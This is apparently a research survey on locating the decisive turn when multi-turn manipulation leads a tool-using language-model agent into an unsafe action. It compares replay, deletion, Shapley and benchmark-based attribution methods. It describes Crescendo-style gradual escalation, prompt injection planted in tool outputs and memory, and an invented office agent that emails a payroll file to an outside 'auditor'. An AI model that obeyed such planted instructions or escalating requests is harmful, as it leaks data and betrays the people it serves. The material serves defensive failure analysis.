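# Locating the decisive turn in multi-turn manipulation of language model agents

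## Multi-turn manipulation and what makes a turn decisive

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read files, search a mailbox, send messages or change records. Multi-turn manipulation leads such an agent into an unsafe action over several user messages and tool outputs, none of which looks dangerous alone. Investigators usually have a complete log afterwards and want to know which part of it caused the action. The answer determines what developers should repair and, if they train on the log, what they should penalise.

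The usual method is to read the log, or have another model read it, and name the step that went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that such a label cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. To avoid this problem, other researchers re-run the agent with one step changed, delete turns for as long as the failure persists (delta debugging), or compare failed runs with successful ones. Researchers disagree about whether one step is decisive, a small set of turns is enough to cause the failure, or the failure builds up over the conversation, through the accumulation of context or the way the attacker organises it.

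### How a trajectory is built

A trajectory is the ordered record of a run: user messages, model replies, tool calls, tool outputs and memory entries. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the observation that comes back. A turn is one user message and the model's response, which in an agent may include a dozen tool calls. A component is any single item in the trajectory to which a method can attribute a failure, such as a user message or tool output.

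The model's reply at turn t, r_t, depends on the new message q_t and the conversation history H_{t−1}, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *MT-JailBench* as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}). The program then adds both the message and the reply to the history. Text from turn 2 therefore still affects the reply at turn 9, as do the model's own earlier answers. A filter that inspects only the current message misses all of this earlier text. In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety mechanisms confined to one turn are inherently inadequate, because the harmful aim may become visible only across a whole session or several sessions.

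Manipulation can enter the history through two channels, one of which is the user's own messages. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced the Crescendo attack, an early form of gradual escalation. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related topic and raises the demands step by step, building each request on what the model has just written. The paper compares the attack to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has granted a small favour becomes more likely to grant a large one.

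The other channel is content that the agent fetches, such as a web page, a file, a tool output or an entry in its long-term memory. Planting instructions there is called prompt injection, and the user may not know about them. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction stored in memory was the main cause of a disclosure that came after a series of ordinary tool operations. Memory can also mislead an agent without an attacker. In an example from *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks for an update on a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund because its memory holds earlier refunds that earned high ratings.

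A judge, which can be a model, a classifier or a person, decides whether the result counts as unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a response or action the judge labels unsafe.

### An office agent and a payroll file

An invented case makes the definitions easier to follow. An office agent can search a company's files and send email. By the end of a conversation it has emailed the payroll file to an outsider. Five components of the trajectory matter:

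- c1: the user claims a role in the finance department.
- c2: the user makes a harmless file request.
- c3: a tool output contains a planted note that names an outside "auditor".
- c4: the user repeats the role claim.
- c5: the user asks the agent to send "the usual pack".

The unsafe action occurs only if c3, c5, and at least one of c1 and c4 are present. The request in c2 does not affect whether it occurs, so a method that attributes the action to c2 is wrong.

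No real agent follows a rule this simple, but the example is useful because the right answer is known in advance, which is almost never true of a real trajectory. For the same reason, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests an attribution method on artificial systems with planted causes. The example also mixes the two channels and leaves open whether the user is dishonest. A real member of the finance staff could have typed all four user messages, in which case the planted note is the only hostile item in the record.

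### The effect of a step

Agents do not behave the same way twice. The model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, and even with that randomness turned off, as Shah notes, a hosted model's output can vary with the way the provider's hardware groups requests. A log is thus one draw among many possible ones. The outcome to explain is a probability p, the chance that the agent takes the unsafe action, and the effect of step i is

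p(original) − p(step i changed).

If the agent sends the file in 8 of 10 re-runs of the original conversation, but in only 3 of 10 after an investigator alters a message, the estimated effect of that message is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, with a wide margin of error because each version was run only ten times. An effect near zero means that altering the message made little or no difference, and a negative effect means that the original message made the agent less likely to send the file.

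p(original) should be estimated from replays rather than set to 1, because an agent that failed once may succeed after taking the same action again. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark in which models try to repair failed runs of a simulated back-office agent. They replayed the agent's own action unchanged at a random step in each failed run and let the agent continue. It then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Comparing an edited re-run only with the recorded failure would credit all of that recovery to the edit, so they subtract the success rate of the unedited replay at the same step from the edited re-run's rate.

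"Changed" also needs a definition, because an investigator can delete the component, replace it with neutral text, substitute a correct version, or have the model generate that step again, and these are different experiments. Deletion, for example, also shortens the conversation, which might itself affect the result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using 264 ordinary task conversations. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to the original length. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so length accounted for almost none of the increase in these conversations.

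Attribution means assigning responsibility for an outcome to components, as a score, a ranking or a single choice. The simplest form, leave-one-out, removes or neutralises one component at a time, restores it before moving to the next, and uses the effect on the outcome as that component's score.

### Necessary, sufficient and interacting causes

Leave-one-out tests whether a component was necessary, meaning that the action does not occur when only that component is removed. A component is sufficient if it produces the action without the others. A component can have one property without the other. For example, a lit match is necessary for a particular fire but not sufficient, because the fire also needs something to burn.

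Qian and colleagues measure how necessary and how sufficient a single sentence s in the history C was for the agent's action a. Their "drop" is log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s), which is large when the sentence was needed. Their "hold" is log p(a | s) − log p(a | C), which is high when the sentence nearly suffices alone. Adding the two cancels the full-history term and leaves log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s), which compares the sentence alone with the rest of the history. The sum gives a usable ranking, but it doesn't show whether a sentence scored well because it was necessary or because it was sufficient, which a person deciding what to repair would want to know.

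Interaction is the case in which the effect of one component depends on which others are present. For two components i and j one can measure it as

[p(both) − p(only j)] − [p(only i) − p(neither)].

The first bracket is the effect of i when j is present, and the second is the effect of i when j is absent. A positive result means the components need each other, as with those joined by "and" in the office rule. The result is negative when either component can stand in for the other, as with the two role claims joined by "or".

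Single-step scores go wrong when steps interact. Shah works through a failure that requires two bad steps. If the investigator holds one step at its bad value while testing the other, each appears fully responsible, and their shares of the blame add up to about 2 instead of 1. If the investigator lets the other step vary, each appears almost irrelevant. Both results are correct given how the other step was treated, but a single number per step doesn't record that choice.

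### Rescoring and regenerating

To replay a trajectory is to run it again with something changed, and researchers do this in two ways that give different answers.

In rescoring, the investigator edits one component of the record, leaves everything after it unchanged, and computes how probable the recorded action now is, without having the model generate new text. Qian and colleagues rescore by revealing the history to the model one component at a time and noting where the probability of the recorded action jumps. Rescoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell a model as an online service often withhold. It also requires a separate pass for every component tested. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) use small open models as stand-ins for the agent's own and count about 41 passes per question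 for leave-one-out on their benchmark.

Regenerating discards the record after the chosen step. The investigator restores the situation at that step, makes the change and lets the agent continue, so every later reply and tool call is new. Shah's system does this. It takes far more computation. Running real tools again would also repeat their side effects, such as sending a payroll file, so Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools.

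Suppose the agent answered c1 in the office conversation by greeting the user as a colleague from finance, and an investigator then removes c1. Rescoring leaves the greeting in the record, so the role claim remains in the agent's own words, while regenerating removes it. Rescoring therefore measures what causal inference calls the direct effect, the influence that does not pass through the later steps, and regenerating measures the total effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that if an agent's early error also moved a file or altered a record, a corrected history no longer matches the state of the system. To measure the total effect, the investigator must either restart from before the error or correct both the history and the system's state.

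Regenerating from an early step also resamples every later step, including whichever one mattered. Shah points out that an irrelevant early step can therefore seem influential.

Studies of conversations often keep the recorded user messages and regenerate only the model's replies. Li and colleagues do this in a procedure they call Turn Surgery, which neutralises one model reply at a time. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) also do this, replacing a user turn with neutral text and replaying the remaining user turns unchanged. The approach is sensible because the original user isn't available to respond to the new replies. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any effect that would have come through the user reacting differently.

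A fixed replay keeps the recorded user messages even when the model's replies change, and how much this matters depends on the attack. Three of the five multi-turn attacks compared by Zhang, Wei and colleagues use messages written before the conversation starts. For these, a fixed replay is close to what would have happened, though even these methods reword a message that fails. In Crescendo, the attacker writes each message after seeing the model's last reply. If a changed turn 3 makes the model refuse at turn 4, a real attacker would try another approach at turn 5, but the recorded user continues as though the model had agreed. The replay can therefore make turn 3 look more decisive than it was, because it shows only that the recorded script would have failed, and the attacker might still have succeeded by adapting.

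### Where the failure showed, where it began and where someone could have stopped it

"Which turn caused the failure?" can refer to the turn where the failure became visible, the turn where it began, or the turn where it could have been stopped. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from identifying one of these turns but describing it as another.

Visibility is the easiest criterion to apply and the least informative. Huo and colleagues observe that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions. Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call is the most visible step, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

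There are several competing definitions of where a failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark, defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction alone would turn failure into success. When several mistakes qualify, the paper chooses the earliest as a tie-breaking convention, which does not show that the earliest mattered most. The definition also assumes that the steps after the correction go right, but an agent in an actual re-run could make another mistake.

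The earliest mistake in a run is a poor substitute for the decisive one. *AgentRx* (2026) re-examines a run in which the Who&When annotators blamed step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not open some documents. The agent later recovered, so that step cannot have caused the task to fail.

An action may have more than one source. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The decision to cancel traces back to the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first request. Similarly, in the payroll email, the outside address came from the planted note, the choice of file from the request for "the usual pack", and the apparent authority from the role claims.

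The last moment for prevention is a different point again, and it depends on who would intervene. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, examine when the agent can no longer recover by itself. They restart a coding agent many times from successive steps of a failed run, estimate its chance of success from each, and place the point of no return at the first step after which they can be confident that the chance stays at or below 15%. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, examine when an outside monitor could still intervene. They mark the step at which the risk first becomes observable, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which intervention still prevents the harm. *PASTABench* (2026) marks a similar window, from the first warning sign to the round before irreversible harm. A monitor can still have plenty of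 time to block a harmful action, such as sending an email, after the agent has passed its own point of no return.

Some definitions merge the questions on purpose. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automated incident handling, defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted. This definition is practical for an operations team, but it means that the root cause changes when the team gains a new control, even though the incident has not.

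There is some evidence that a model can be better at correcting a failed run in hindsight than at correcting it live. Canale and Soulis tested four models on the same 62 failing runs under two conditions. In the first, the model saw the whole run, knew the run had failed and proposed one corrective action. In the second, it watched the run unfold and could replace one action before the agent carried it out. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the agent's success rate over the unedited replay by 45.2 points in hindsight and 30.6 points live. The other three models showed no clear gap, so the finding rests on one model.

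For the office agent, the three answers are far apart. The failure becomes visible when the agent sends the email to an outside address. It began with either the first role claim or the planted note, depending on the definition. A check on the recipient's address would have stopped it at the last step, without any knowledge of the earlier conversation.

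## The view that one step is decisive and can be found by re-running the agent

The main argument for looking for a single decisive step is that anyone who repairs the office agent has to change something in particular, such as a prompt, a permission or a check on one tool. On the project page of the Who&When benchmark, Zhang and colleagues argue that developers cannot act on a system's failure until they know which agent failed and when. Accountability requires the same information when several suppliers provide the agents in one system, because someone has to establish whose agent went wrong. A single step is also easy to check, because an investigator can correct it, let the agent continue and see whether the failure goes away.

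The best evidence for this view comes from coding agents. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed attempts to fix bugs or add features in real software, and two annotators marked the earliest decisive step in each. For 30 of these failures, chosen at random, the annotators wrote a correction for the marked step without looking at the reference solution, then let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded. The study had no unedited replays for comparison, but 30 successes in a row would be practically impossible by luck, even if every run had the 27.7% chance of recovering unaided that Canale and Soulis measured for their back-office agent.

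A bigger reservation is how Wang and colleagues selected their cases. They wanted each failure to have one identifiable origin, so they kept only runs that failed exactly one test, which cut the collection from 364 runs to 102. Their result shows that correcting one step usually repairs a failure with one narrow symptom, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a count much less favourable to this view, for customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail settings. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final database. Checking every point in each run revealed such a step in only 39 of 257 failures (15%). In the other failures, the agent had typically done nothing irreversible but had left out something the customer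 needed. This definition is stricter than one based on correction, since an investigator can still correct an agent at the moment it gives up. Even so, searching for a single bad action will find nothing in a run where the agent's fault was stopping too early.

### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When labels each failed run with its earliest decisive step:

t* = min { t : the run succeeds once step t is corrected }

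The dataset contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems, each made up of several language model agents working together. The systems were answering general questions, many of which need web searches and files. A program assembled 126 of the systems, which produced one log each, with an average of 9 steps. The other 58 logs come from one hand-built system, Magentic-One, and average 29 steps. Three experts annotated each log and discussed it until they agreed on the responsible agent and step. The labels therefore record expert judgement about what a correction would have achieved, not necessarily the result of running one.

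### Reading the transcript

The method that takes the least compute is to give a model the log and ask it which step was the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once. In the second, it goes through the log step by step and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In the third, it does a binary search, repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining log contains the error.

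*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists results for GPT-4o without access to the correct answers. GPT-4o named the right step in 10.4% of cases when it read the whole log, 13.3% when it went step by step and 13.5% when it used binary search. Picking a step at random succeeds in 14.4% of cases, so none of these methods did better than chance. They were more useful for finding the responsible agent. GPT-4o identified the agent in 51.9% of cases when it read the whole log, compared with 23.7% for a random choice.

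Accuracy has risen considerably since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to newer models with a plain prompt. The best of them identified the right step in about half of the generated logs and more than a third of the hand-crafted ones.

Other groups improved the procedure instead of the model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) still uses GPT-4o, which identifies which earlier steps each step relied on for information, traces back from the visible failure, shortlists up to four candidates, and judges whether repairing each would have let the run succeed. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar plan. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained for the task. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang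 and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on the internal activations of an open model as that model processes the log.

| Method | Right step, generated logs | Right step, hand-crafted logs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | Ge and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | Ge and colleagues |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% | Rafi and colleagues |
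| FALAT, best model for each set | 46.0% | 29.1% | Rafi and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | Jin and colleagues |
| Error-propagation method with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |

Differences of a few points between these rows mean little. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of only 63 generated and 28 hand-crafted logs, so one more correct answer on the hand-crafted set, which is harder, adds 3.6 points. Scores also depend on who runs the test and with which model. CHIEF, an earlier method, scores between 10% and 17% on the hand-crafted logs in the tests by Rafi and colleagues, 24% in those by Jin and colleagues, and 29% in the comparison that Liao and colleagues report. The table also leaves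 out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on seven small open models to pick out the faulty step. These probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. On the generated logs, the probes found the step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the best prompt for each model found it in 11% to 24%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers express. But the probes learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark and the prompted models did not, so the probes may have done better because they learned where annotators tend to place the label.

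### Who&When Pro and injected errors

*Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor benchmark, avoids human labels by replaying successful runs exactly up to some step and injecting a failure there. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known in advance.

Jin and colleagues tested several methods on 1,251 text-based runs from the new benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna identified the right step in 33% of cases when it read the whole log at once and in 64% when it read step by step. On the generated logs of the original Who&When, the same model scored 27% and 32%. Reading step by step probably helps so much more on the new benchmark because everything before the injected error comes from a successful run, so the first mistake a reader meets is usually the right answer. In a natural failure, the agent may have made and corrected several mistakes before the one that mattered.

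ReCast reached 91% on the same runs, but that score is not evidence that it would find the cause of a natural failure that often. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that in one part of the benchmark, the runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent, the point where the agent's reasoning stops reveals the faulty step. Judges that the auditors fine-tuned on these labels, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored 99.7% to 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the auditors added ordinary task-related reasoning after that point. The audit does not cover ReCast, but ReCast was also trained on the same benchmark, an advantage it did not have on Who&When.

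A transcript may also omit the cause of a failure. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures, and human reviewers traced 56 of them to the software that carries a model's tool call to the tool. A judge that read the full transcripts blamed the model for 97 of the 102. The transcripts contained the call the model wrote, which was not always the call the tool received, so a better judge would not have solved this problem.

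### Comparing failed and successful runs

Programmers can locate a bug by running many tests and comparing which parts of the code ran in the failed tests and which ran in the successful ones. The technique is called spectrum-based fault localization, and Ge and colleagues adapt it to agents in a system called FAMAS. They run the failed task another 20 times. A language model then reduces every log to a list of triples, each made up of an agent, an action and the resulting state, and merges triples that mean the same thing. Each triple in the original failed run receives a suspiciousness score:

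S = α · K · (1 + β) · (1 + γ)

K is an existing formula from software testing, known as Kulczynski2:

K = ½ [ n_cf / (n_cf + n_uf) + n_cf / (n_cf + n_cs) ]

Here n_cf is the number of failed runs that contain the action, n_uf is the number of failed runs without it, and n_cs is the number of successful runs that contain it. The first fraction is the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the second is the share of runs with the action that fail. FAMAS discounts repetition within a run, so a run with f occurrences of the action adds λ^(f−1) to n_cf or n_cs, where λ is 0.9.

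The other terms adjust for the habits of each agent:

- γ is the number of runs that contain the action divided by the number in which its agent appears.
- β is the action's share of everything that agent does across the runs.
- α is 1 + log_{1/λ}(f), where f counts how often the action occurs in the original failed run.

Suppose that 12 of the 21 runs fail and 9 succeed. A bad web search occurs once in each of 10 failed and 2 successful runs, which gives K = ½(10/12 + 10/12) = 0.83. A planning step that occurs once in every run gets K = ½(12/12 + 12/21) = 0.79, although its presence doesn't help predict the outcome. If both agents appear in all 21 runs, and we ignore β, multiplying by γ ranks the planning step higher, with 0.79 × 2 = 1.57 against 0.83 × 1.57 = 1.31 for the web search.

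Repetition can reverse that order because α has a very large effect. With λ at 0.9, α is 1 for an action that occurs once in the failed run and about 7.6 for one that occurs twice. FAMAS therefore strongly favours repeated actions. This suits systems that keep retrying a bad search, as Magentic-One does in the example Ge and colleagues use to explain the method.

On Who&When, FAMAS identified the responsible agent in 57.6% of cases and the responsible action in 29.4%. The adjustments help, since K alone identified the action in only 21.2%. Most of the gain came from the hand-crafted logs, where FAMAS reached 41.4%, higher than any method in the table above. The comparison is not quite fair, because a correct answer in FAMAS is a triple, and one triple can cover several steps that repeat the same action. FAMAS also requires the correct answer to the task to determine which re-runs succeeded,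 and Liao and colleagues exclude it from their comparison for that reason. It is also slow, averaging about 105 minutes per failure.

The score remains a correlation. If an agent apologises after every failed search, the apology will look as suspicious as the search.

### Changing a step and running on

Intervening can separate the search from the apology, because removing the apology does not change the outcome. Shah's Causal Agent Replay lets an investigator make five kinds of change: draw the agent's action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool output, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. For attribution, the system draws step k again, lets the agent continue many times, and measures how far the share of bad outcomes moves from the original result, with a confidence interval for each estimate.

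Re-running the agent from one step also redraws every later step, so a step that did nothing can score as high as the decisive one. Suppose a recorded run of three steps ended badly, only step 2 affects the outcome, and the agent chooses badly there in 60% of draws. Redrawing step 3 leaves the bad choice in place, so every continuation ends badly and the effect is 0. Redrawing step 2 lowers the share of bad outcomes from 100% to 60%, an effect of 0.4. Redrawing step 1 also has an effect of 0.4, because the agent then makes the choice at step 2 again.

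To choose among the scores, Shah defines the cause, or "locus", as the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the example this is step 2, the last point at which a new decision could still rescue the run.

The rule works in this example, and Shah confirms that it finds the right step in an artificial three-step system. On long runs, its result depends heavily on the number of continuations. With too few, the interval for a late step with a modest effect includes zero, so the rule picks an earlier step. With 50 steps and 95% intervals, one or two irrelevant late steps may appear to matter by chance, and the rule always picks the latest step that appears to matter. Its answer also differs in kind from the Who&When label. If correcting either step 4 or step 9 would have saved the run, the Who&When label is step 4, but the locus rule picks step 9 if redrawing that step has a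 measurable effect. Neither method is necessarily wrong when they disagree this way, since one failure can have several defensible answers.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version instead of resampling it. For each step of a failed run, a model writes three slightly edited versions, and the system carries out the remaining steps with each. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Across arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing tasks, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1, which again favours the view that failures can be traced to particular steps.

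This evidence has two weaknesses. First, Bonagiri and colleagues re-execute the steps only when a program, such as a Python interpreter, can do so. For the web search and medical tasks, a model predicts whether the edited run would have succeeded. They checked 30 of these repairs by hand on each task set and found the prediction right in 91% and 86% of cases. Second, the model that wrote the corrections had the right answer as a reference. Without it, results on the web search tasks fell by 21 percentage points, a large drop given that the method had repaired 21.9% of those failures.

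Crediting a step if any of three attempts succeeds is also lenient when later steps vary at random. Canale and Soulis measured a 27.7% rate of unaided recovery. At that rate, an edit with no effect would succeed at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.723³, or 62%. None of the replay methods they review compares each edited run with an unedited run from the same step. These methods include REFLECT, which patches a suspected step and replays the run to test the suspicion, and SymTrace. The correction needed for unaided recovery varies between systems. In SymTrace's dataset, unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9% of failures.

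An agent's failure can sometimes be repaired without locating the step that caused it. On the programming tasks, a simple method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, against 41.2% for CausalFlow. Its changes were larger than CausalFlow's, which matters more to someone trying to learn what went wrong than to someone who just wants working code.

### Two role claims that cover for each other

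In the office example, removing only the planted note (c3) prevents the email, and so does removing only the request for "the usual pack" (c5). Removing only one of the two role claims (c1 or c4) changes nothing, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore scores c3 and c5 at 1 and both role claims at 0, the same as the harmless request c2. An investigator who trusted these scores would conclude that the agent's acceptance of an unverified job title did not contribute to the leak.

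Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, avoid this mistake. Imagine adding the components to an empty conversation one at a time. At some point the conditions for the email are complete, and the component that completes them gets the credit for that ordering. The Shapley value of a component is its average credit over all possible orderings. For component i among n components,

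φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [ v(components up to and including i) − v(components before i) ]

where the sum covers all n! orderings, and v is 1 if the agent sends the email with those components present and 0 if it does not.

The request c2 never completes the conditions, so its value is 0 and it can be left out of the count. The other four have 4! = 24 orderings. The first role claim, c1, completes the conditions only if c3 and c5 come before it and c4 comes after it. So c1 must be third and c4 last, which leaves 2 possible orders for c3 and c5. c1 therefore has a value of 2/24 = 1/12, and by the same reasoning so does c4.

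The planted note completes the conditions whenever it comes last, which happens in 6 orderings. It also completes them in third place if c5 and one role claim come before it. There are two choices of role claim and two ways to order the pair, which adds 4 orderings, for a total of 10 out of 24, or 5/12. By symmetry, c5 has the same value. Putting c2 back multiplies every count by 5, because c2 can go in any of five places.

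| Component | Does the agent send the email without it? | Orderings of 120 in which it completes the conditions | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, first role claim | Yes | 10 | 1/12 |
| c2, harmless file request | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| c3, planted note | No | 50 | 5/12 |
| c4, repeated role claim | Yes | 10 | 1/12 |
| c5, request for "the usual pack" | No | 50 | 5/12 |

The role claims now have a share of the responsibility, and the values add up to 1, but the share depends on how often the user made the claim. If an investigator treated the two messages as one component, there would be three equally necessary conditions, each with a value of 1/3. When the messages are counted separately, each gets 1/12, so the role claim gets only 1/6 in total. A manipulator who repeats a tactic therefore lowers the tactic's score, both per message and overall. The investigator also can't see from a value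 of 1/12 that removing both claims together would have prevented the email, which is the fact that matters for a repair.

The other difficulty is the number of runs required. Five components have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, while 40 have about a trillion, and a real agent needs several runs for each subset because its behaviour varies. Shah instead estimates the values from a random sample of orderings. In an artificial system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third. The estimates summed to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. Shah has not checked the method in this way on a real agent, where nobody knows the right values.

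### From one step to a smallest set of steps

Some failures have no decisive step in the Who&When sense. If an agent makes two independent errors and either is enough to spoil the result, correcting only one still leaves a failure. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the target of FALAT as the smallest set of steps whose correction, with later steps free to adapt, would produce the expected outcome. In this example the set has two members. When it has only one, the definition reduces to that of Who&When.

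This is a real concession by researchers who otherwise work within the single-step view, but it changes their definition more than their method. FALAT returns one step to match the benchmark's labels, and it asks a model whether a correction would have worked instead of running the agent again. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that failures arising from several interacting errors may not fit their assumption that a small set of steps is responsible. FALAT also seems better at finding the approximate location of an error than the exact step. On the hand-crafted logs, it named the exact step in at most 29.1% of cases and came within five steps of it in up to 53.4%.

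The set definition does not help with the office agent either. Neutralising either c3 or c5 alone is enough to prevent the email, so the smallest set has one member, {c3} or {c5}. Neutralising the pair of role claims would also be enough, but the search for a minimum never returns that pair because it is larger. A smallest set therefore shows the fewest corrections that would avert the failure, but not everything the failure depended on.

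### From failed tasks to manipulation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that failed a task when nobody was trying to mislead them. The exception is Shah's support agent with the hidden refund instruction, and that is a single demonstration.

The reasoning about re-runs and single removals applies to manipulation with little change. Manipulation is easier to study in one respect, because the outcome is often recorded. An investigator can look up whether the agent sent a file to an outside address, without needing a judge to grade an answer.

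The accuracy figures do not transfer to manipulation. Who&When labels identify an agent and one of its steps, and Jin and colleagues say they consider only the model's own actions as candidates. After a manipulation, the investigator also wants to know which user message or tool output led the agent astray. Transcript-based methods look for errors, such as a wrong calculation or a poor search, but a manipulated agent may have given a sensible reply at every turn until the last.

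The definition of a decisive step is also much less useful for manipulated conversations than for failed tasks. Few replacements for a given step in a failed task will lead to the right answer, but a manipulated agent could have avoided the harm by refusing at almost any turn, as long as it kept refusing. If refusal counts as a correction, most of the agent's steps are decisive, and the earliest is often its first reply. To get a useful answer, an investigator has to restrict which corrections count, for example to replies that would have been reasonable given what the agent knew at the time.

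FAMAS cannot distinguish one user message from another if the investigator replays the recorded user script, because each message then occurs in every run, failed or successful, and K is the same for all of them. The method can still give information about the agent's actions. To compare user messages, the investigator would have to vary them between runs.

Resampling the agent's action has a different limitation. If the planted note persuades the office agent every time, resampling its decision produces the same email, so the effect is zero at every step and the locus rule returns no step, even though the attack succeeds every time. To detect the note's influence, the investigator has to change the tool output itself. Causal Agent Replay allows this, and other researchers have tested it on planted content in tools and memory.

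## The view that a small set of turns is enough and can be found by deletion

The office agent emails the payroll file only if the planted note, the request for "the usual pack" and a role claim are all present. The rest of the conversation has no effect on the outcome. If most manipulation works like this, the cause is usually a small set of turns rather than a single turn or the whole conversation. The investigator should look for that set by deleting as much of the trajectory as possible while the unsafe action persists.

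Programmers have long used deletion to find which inputs crash software. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a crash in the Mozilla web browser that followed 95 recorded user actions. Their program re-ran the browser with different parts of the list left out and found that 3 of the actions were enough to cause the crash. It also cut the web page involved from 896 lines to one. Both reductions together took 139 runs and 35 minutes on a computer of the time. A conversation is also a recorded list of user actions, so the method seems well suited to it.

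### How delta debugging works

Deleting components one at a time is slow when the input is long. The algorithm of Zeller and Hildebrandt, called ddmin, tries large deletions first. It needs a failing input c and a test that reports, for any subset of c, whether the failure still occurs. It starts with n = 2 and proceeds as follows:

1. Split c into n parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part alone. If one of them still produces the failure, discard everything else and return to step 1 with that part and n = 2.
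3. If none does, test each complement, which is c with one part removed. If a complement still produces the failure, keep it, lower n by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
4. If no complement does either, double n, up to one component per part, and return to step 1. Stop if the parts are already single components.

By the time the algorithm stops, it has tried to remove every remaining component and failed each time. The result S is therefore 1-minimal:

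test(S) = failure, and test(S without i) ≠ failure for every component i in S.

A 1-minimal set need not be the smallest one. Suppose the office conversation also contained a message, c6, that was enough by itself to make the agent send the file. An investigator who deleted c6 early would still see the email go out, because the other components are enough, and would finish with a set of three although a set of one existed. Finding the smallest set by testing alone can require trying every subset, so Zeller and Hildebrandt settle for 1-minimality.

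Slides by Zeller give a worst case of |c|² + 3|c| tests and a best case of log₂|c|, where |c| is the number of components. For 40 components, that is 1,720 tests at worst and five or six at best, while testing every subset would take about a trillion. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the worst case arises when no test gives a usable result until the parts are single components, and after that the last complement tried is always the one that still fails.

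Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, list the assumptions behind delta debugging and warn that they may not hold in practice. Monotonicity means that adding components to a failing set never stops the failure. Unambiguity means that if two sets both produce the failure, the components they share also produce it. Consistency means that every test gives a definite yes or no. If monotonicity or unambiguity does not hold, ddmin still returns a 1-minimal set, but other sets may exist, some of them smaller. If repeating a test can give a different result, even the 1-minimal guarantee is lost.

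### Two answers for the office agent

The table shows ddmin on the office conversation. The components stay in their original order, and when they do not divide evenly, the smaller part comes first.

| Test | Components kept | Email sent? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1, c2 | No | Test the other part |
| 2 | c3, c4, c5 | Yes | Discard c1 and c2, split again |
| 3 | c3 | No | Test the other part |
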